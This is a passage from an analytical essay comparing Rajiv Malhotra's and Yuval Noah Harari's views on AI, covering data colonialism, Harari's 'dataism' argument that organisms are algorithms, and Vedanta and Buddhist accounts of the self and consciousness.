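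Malhotra says a digital colony exports raw data for nothing and buys back the products that foreign companies make from it (p. 113). He cites Zimbabwe, which agreed to give the Chinese company CloudWalk facial recognition data on its citizens in exchange for surveillance technology. Harari compares individuals who trade their data for free email and cat videos to African and Native American tribes who sold whole countries for beads.

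Malhotra wants rules that require payment for data to the places it comes from, similar to those for medicinal plants. Drug companies used to take plants from poor countries, patent the active molecule and sell the medicine back, until international rules gave the countries of origin some protection. His proposal is more specific than Harari's call to regulate data ownership, but data is harder to trace than plants because engineers can rarely tell how much one village's photographs contributed to a model.

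On page 116 Malhotra calls the rise of the platforms the return of the East India Company, a trading firm founded in 1600 that came to rule much of India. The Company wanted profit and depended on Indians who found it worthwhile to cooperate. Malhotra sees founders who sell their start-ups to foreign giants, and careless politicians, as the successors of those Indians. He told the law journal that Yogi Adityanath, the Hindu nationalist chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, had made a "serious blunder" by letting foreigners gather data at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage.

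The analogy has limits, because Google doesn't have an army or collect taxes, as the Company did. The Indian government can also shut out foreign apps, as it did in 2020 when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps almost overnight. Malhotra approves of the ban but calls it defensive (p. 353). He has some reason to, because a country can do without a video app more easily than it can replace Android, Google's operating system for phones. He also criticizes the Indian telecom company Reliance Jio for planning to build a phone on Android without settling whether it would control the source code, which risked making it permanently dependent on Google (p. 320).

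Harari told The Week in March 2025 that Indians in the nineteenth century ignored the invention of trains, and that the British then conquered them with a technology they didn't have. The analogy is weak, because the East India Company had conquered most of India before the first passenger railway opened there in 1853. Even India can't match the United States and China alone, so Harari sensibly recommends that it pool research money with the European Union, Brazil, Australia and its South Asian neighbours, and agree with them on rules. He also wants institutions that test AI for bias against women, castes and religions. Malhotra puts Indian ownership first. India could do both, but Harari's tests would have to cover Indian systems as well as foreign ones.

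### Balakrishnan on "Western universalism"

Malhotra's case for Indian-owned AI rests on his older complaint about Western universalism. *The threats of 'Western Universalism'* (Balakrishnan, 2021), a review in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, presents his whole book as an extension of that complaint. Ajit Balakrishnan, who founded the web portal Rediff, mostly summarizes the book and never says whether he agrees with the complaint. He barely criticizes the book, and finds Malhotra's point of view "worth a careful read" because of his background in computing.

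That left Malhotra little to answer, and he is not known to have replied. His website lists the review with the book's other press coverage. He has not dropped the idea. Organiser (2023) describes an anthology he edited with two colleagues as building on the book's framework. The anthology's contents list, on Malhotra's website (*The Power of Future Machines*, 2024), includes a chapter on AI as an "enabler" of Western universalism.

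Balakrishnan reports an example that exposes a weakness in the frame. Malhotra objects when Western intellectuals equate Black Lives Matter with the struggles of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, on the grounds that caste is not race. But Indians have made the comparison themselves. The anti-caste reformer Jotirao Phule dedicated a book in 1873 to the Americans who had fought slavery, and in 1972 Dalit activists in Bombay named themselves the Dalit Panthers, after the Black Panthers. An AI system trained only on Indian writing would still encounter the comparison.

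## Whether a human being is an algorithm

Even if India owned every algorithm it uses, Indians could still come to believe that they are algorithms. Malhotra opposes this belief in his fourth battleground, which he describes as a battle between algorithm and being. In *Homo Deus*, Harari makes it the foundation of dataism, and he explains dataism so persuasively that it can be hard to tell how much of it he believes.

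### The case for dataism

In *The Religion of Data*, an excerpt from the last chapter of *Homo Deus*, Harari traces dataism to biology and computer science. Biologists after Darwin gradually came to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, and computer scientists after Alan Turing learned to build electronic ones. Dataists hold that the same mathematical laws apply to both kinds of algorithm, and that *King Lear* and the flu virus are therefore two patterns of data flow that a scholar could analyse with the same tools.

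Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations and reaching decisions. He gives the example of a baboon that sees bananas on a tree and a lion nearby. The baboon has to weigh the risk of starving against the risk of being eaten, and it does so by feeling hungry and afraid. Baboons whose feelings led them to misjudge such risks left fewer descendants. Harari therefore sees a feeling as a calculation that natural selection has refined over millions of years.

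The full argument has five steps. The first three are close to a numbered list in *Homo Deus*. Briggs goes through that list and attacks it in *Yuval Noah Harari's Bad Argument*.

1. Every animal, humans included, is a collection of organic algorithms.
2. The material of a calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads and two beads make four on a wooden abacus or a plastic one.
3. There is therefore no reason to think that organic algorithms can do anything that electronic ones will never match.
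4. Intelligence, the ability to solve problems, can exist without consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain or love.
5. A thing's worth is its contribution to data processing, so authority should go to whatever processes data best.

Briggs rejects the first step on the grounds that organisms are living beings, but Harari could reply that a living being may also be an algorithm. A better secular objection is that what is true of calculation may not be true of everything else bodies do. A computer can model digestion in detail without digesting any food. The American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about minds in 1980, remarking that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people wet. A silicon machine could feel pain if feeling pain is like adding, but if it is like digesting, even a perfect model of pain would involve no pain.

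Scientists and philosophers still disagree about which comparison is right, so Harari overstates their agreement when he calls the idea that organisms are algorithms "current scientific dogma". The reviewer in proto.life's *The Misguided Pessimism of Homo Deus* (2017) expected a lot of biology from the book but found a treatise on computing that relied on this one premise. In ThePrint's *Is Israeli writer Yuval Harari a real scholar or a fake*, the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan calls Harari's work "riddled with errors", but a general complaint about accuracy doesn't establish whether this premise is false.

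Searle's objection does little to weaken Harari's forecast about jobs, which doesn't depend on machines having feelings. The last step of the dataist argument is more vulnerable, because it is a value judgement that the first four steps don't support. Someone could accept all four and still think that a dog's pain matters, however little data the dog processes. Harari's Dataists compare humans to horses, which people replaced with cars instead of trying to upgrade. But people replaced horses because they wanted faster transport. If humans were replaced too, it is unclear whose purposes the data processing would serve.

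### How much of it Harari believes

Harari attributes the harshest lines in the excerpt to the Dataists, who dismiss talk of sacred human experience as sentimental humbug and call experience "just an outdated biochemical algorithm". Elsewhere in *Homo Deus* he states flatly, as his own view, that organisms are algorithms. The review magazine *Inference* quotes him describing human beings as "lacking a single inner voice or a single self".

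Near the end of the book, Harari admits that nobody knows how data flows could produce subjective experience, and that scientists may discover that organisms aren't algorithms. He calls a critical examination of dataism an urgent task and closes with three questions. He first asks, "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" The other two are whether intelligence or consciousness is more valuable, and what will happen to society when unconscious algorithms know people better than they know themselves. A 2018 Public Discourse article called this ending confusing. The complaint is fair, since Harari spends much of the book drawing conclusions from a premise he questions on the last page.

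Harari was clearer in his 2017 talk at Carnegie Council, where he said that he was describing possibilities and that people could still choose among them. He also warned that humans know very little about their own minds. They had damaged the natural world by taking control of rivers and forests without understanding them, and he feared they would do the same to their inner lives.

The last chapter of *21 Lessons* is about meditation, and very little in it sounds like dataism. Harari describes his first Vipassana course, in 2000, under the teacher S. N. Goenka. Goenka told students to notice the breath going in and out of their nostrils. Harari couldn't do this for ten seconds before his mind wandered, and he concluded that he had far less control over himself than he had supposed. He then distinguishes the brain, a network of neurons, from the mind, a flow of experiences such as pain and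 anger. He writes that scientists assume the brain produces the mind but can't explain how. The only mind anyone can observe directly is their own, so he recommends studying it through meditation, whereas a Dataist would trust sensor data over the meditator's observations.

These passages suggest that Harari accepts that algorithms explain how organisms behave. He doesn't know whether they also explain what organisms feel, and he never endorses ranking things by how well they process data. Inference contrasts his private devotions with his public deference to science. The two are in some tension, but a person can consistently believe that Google will predict her choices without knowing what it is like to make them.

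### How humanism produces its own defeat

On page 225 Malhotra lists five steps by which humanism causes its own downfall. Most of them have a counterpart in *Homo Deus*.

| Malhotra | Harari | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| The universe has whatever meaning people agree to give it. | Meaning comes from human feelings and choices. | Partly: Malhotra stresses consensus, Harari the individual |
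| The pursuit of human empowerment leads to great advances in science and technology. | Humanists value human life and happiness, so they pay for research to extend both. | Close |
| People come to depend on machines for longer lives, pleasure and a sense of unlimited power. | People use technology to seek immortality, bliss and divinity. | Very close |
| Machines with a few owners run more and more of society, and ordinary people give up their free will. | Authority passes to algorithms, while biologists find no free will to give up. | Close on power, opposed on free will |
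| The individual matters less, and humanism's own products defeat it. | The technologies that humanists wanted make human feelings less important. | Very close |

Harari announces three great projects in his first chapter: immortality, bliss and divinity. By divinity he means godlike powers to create and redesign life. Malhotra names the same three goals in the same order and at the same point in the argument. This is another close parallel in which he does not name Harari, and it comes just after the five-part description of liberalism on the same page. The general idea that ambitious technology could undermine humanist values is easier to find elsewhere. LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, a study guide, sums up Harari's book as a warning of this kind, and plenty of critics of technology had already said as much.

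Malhotra doesn't use Harari's argument against *techno-humanism*, the plan to upgrade people while leaving the human will in charge. Chace, in *Week Three*, quotes Harari's objection that people who can redesign their will can no longer treat it as the ultimate authority, because they can always change what they want. For example, if a woman who hates her job could take a pill that made her love it, consulting her feelings would no longer settle whether she should leave.

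The two men disagree most about free will. Harari thinks humanists were always wrong to believe in it, and that technology merely exposes the mistake. Malhotra thinks people have a real freedom and are giving it up for comfort. But he also criticizes humanism. He calls the idea that there is no "transcendental intelligence" above human beings a myth, and he thinks a society that recognizes only human purposes has nothing firmer to rely on when machines start to shape those purposes.

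That doesn't follow as easily as he suggests. A belief can lose influence in society without being false. Malhotra himself says that digital platforms are weakening dharma in India, and he wouldn't accept this as evidence against dharma.

Malhotra also says humanists regard every grand narrative as a manufactured story that holds society together, sometimes with "crazy glue". Harari has said much the same about religion and money since *Sapiens*. In a News18 column that appears on QOSHE as *How Yuval Noah Harari’s Book 'Nexus' Spreads Lies About Hinduism* (2025), the media scholar Vamsee Juluri objects to how Harari treats stories in *Nexus*. Juluri argues that Hindus live in the stories of Rama and Hanuman, which carry ethical and aesthetic experience, and fears that hostile retellings will destroy a culture's memory. Juluri is concerned with Hindu stories and gods, while Malhotra's fourth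 battleground is about the self, and there he argues with scientists more than with historians.

### Two ways of taking the self apart

In the excerpts on his website, Rajiv Malhotra presents biological materialism fairly. A materialist breaks a person down into organs, cells and chemical processes, and treats sensations, emotions and thoughts as processes of the same kind. On this view, each algorithm consists of smaller algorithms, and none of them has a self. Malhotra reports the evolutionary explanation for why a person still feels like a single self (p. 214). In this account, an organism that treats its parts as one "me" competes better, just as a team with a shared identity tends to beat one without it. This explains why an animal might represent itself as a unit, but not why there is anything it feels like to be that animal.

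Vedanta also takes the everyday self apart. An angry man would normally say "I am angry", as if he and the anger were one thing. A Vedantin asks him to notice that he is aware of the anger, which makes it an object he observes. He can likewise set aside his hand, his memories and his opinion of himself as things seen, and ask who is seeing them. The *ego*, the ordinary sense of being this particular person with this history, is also an object he observes.

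A materialist would stop there, having found only parts. Malhotra's Vedantin keeps asking "who am I?" through *jnana* (knowledge), *dhyana* (deep meditation), *karma* (here, acting without the sense of being the one who acts) or *bhakti* (complete surrender to the divine). When the ego dissolves, Malhotra says, a person recognizes that all experience comes from the Atman, the permanent Self. In his article for AI and Faith, he describes the divinity within as *sat-chit-ananda*, or being, consciousness and bliss.

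The schools of Vedanta disagree about how the Atman relates to *Brahman*, the ultimate reality. Advaita, the non-dualist school, says the two are identical, while followers of the thirteenth-century philosopher Madhva say every self is distinct from God. Malhotra likes to compare the world to a smile and ultimate reality to the face, since a smile cannot exist without a face but a face can exist without smiling.

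Buddhists begin with much the same exercise and reach the opposite conclusion. They sort a person into five groups of changing processes: the body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness. Because consciousness is one of these processes, Buddhists hold that seeing itself comes and goes, with no permanent seer behind it. This doctrine is called *anatman*, "no Atman". Students of Goenka's kind of Vipassana move their attention through the body and watch each sensation appear and fade, partly to learn this at first hand.

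Harari takes the Buddhist side. In *21 Lessons* he explains the Buddha's teaching that everything changes and nothing has an enduring essence, and he finds it more convincing than the grand dramas of other religions. In the 2026 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he described watching words pop into his mind without knowing where they came from, and said he often starts a sentence with no idea how it will end. He added that people dismiss AI as glorified autocomplete, but that anyone who observes their own mind will find that "you have an AI inside you". When the interviewer asked who he was, if not his thoughts, he answered that he was still investigating, then said a person is a constant process of change with nothing stable in it.

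Malhotra would presumably ask who is doing the investigating. A Vedantin can argue that only something that stays the same can notice change, as a passenger needs the riverbank to see that the boat is moving. A Buddhist can answer that memory is enough, since each moment of awareness carries traces of the one before. The Buddhist reply seems sufficient, because each experience could have a subject without any one subject lasting for ever.

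This disagreement causes a problem for Malhotra's idea of dharma, which is supposed to cover Buddhists as well as Hindus, Jains and Sikhs. He writes in AI and Faith that "in all the Dharma traditions, the ultimate Self is divine". Most Buddhists would deny this, and Harari is closer to them than Malhotra is on whether a permanent Self exists. Some later Buddhist texts describe buddha-nature in terms that resemble a Self, but Buddhists have argued for centuries over how to read them.

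### What AI's success can show

Malhotra concedes to his opponents that machines already model emotions well enough for practical use (p. 161), and that artificial systems can behave like living things without being conscious, because "intelligence can be independent of consciousness" (p. 209). Harari bases his forecasts on the same distinction.

These concessions fit Vedanta better than Malhotra's alarm would suggest. Many Vedantins count the intellect among the things that the Self observes and treat it as a subtle kind of matter with no awareness of its own, so they have no reason to be surprised if engineers build one out of silicon. A machine that writes poetry or comforts the lonely is therefore not evidence against the Atman, but it isn't evidence for it either, because materialists also expected such machines.

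Malhotra's wording suggests that he is mainly worried about influence. In an article on his website, he complains that AI has brought materialism in "through the back door" and that leaders of the consciousness movement failed to notice. By that movement he means the interest in meditation that Hindu and Buddhist teachers, including the Dalai Lama, brought to the West from the 1960s on. In AI and Faith, he writes that AI has tilted the debate towards materialism. He also argues that virtual reality and implants will draw people towards external pleasures, while dharma teaches them to look for bliss within. A false philosophy could spread through products like these that people enjoy.

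Harari has the same worry. In the last chapter of *Homo Deus*, he says that dataism could take over the world even if organisms aren't algorithms, since earlier religions became powerful despite their factual mistakes. Although he and Malhotra disagree about what a person is, both think a useful account of a person can become dominant even if it is false.

Surveys could help to show whether it is winning, but Malhotra cites none. The evidence from the United States is not what he would predict. In the government's National Health Interview Survey, the share of adults who meditate rose from about 7.5 percent in 2002 to 17.3 percent in 2022, while digital platforms took over much of daily life. The figures don't refute him, because many of these people want to sleep better and have no interest in the Atman, but they don't show people turning away from inner practice either.

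If a non-believer finds that a complete list of her brain's chemical processes would leave out what her toothache feels like, Malhotra's argument gives her a reason to doubt that physical parts are all there is to her. Materialists have replies to this, and some think the gap is only in our present knowledge. Even if she rejects those replies, she has established only that experience exists. To reach a permanent, divine Self, she would need another argument, or the experience that Malhotra says comes when the ego dissolves. Buddhists meditate for decades and report finding no such Self, so one tradition's experience can't settle the question for an outsider.

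Malhotra also appeals to physics, saying in the introduction to his book that Heisenberg and Schrödinger drew on Vedic insights and that physicists came to accept this approach as one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Schrödinger admired Vedanta and wrote about it, but the standard interpretations don't depend on it, and physicists use his equation without sharing his philosophy. In the same introduction, Malhotra asks whether *rtam*, the Rig Veda's word for the order in all existence, is connected with "algorithm". The words have separate origins, since "algorithm" comes from the name of the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi. His question still shows that he doesn't object to finding patterns in nature, only to the claim that nature contains nothing else.

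Malhotra has since returned to the subject of consciousness. Discussing *The Battle for Consciousness Theory* (2024), he said that new neuroscience research was pushing the boundaries of materialism, and he treated artificial consciousness as a separate possibility from artificial intelligence. The book largely argues that the American writer Ken Wilber appropriated and distorted the ideas of Sri Aurobindo, an Indian philosopher who died in 1950. Malhotra first made this charge in the late 1990s.
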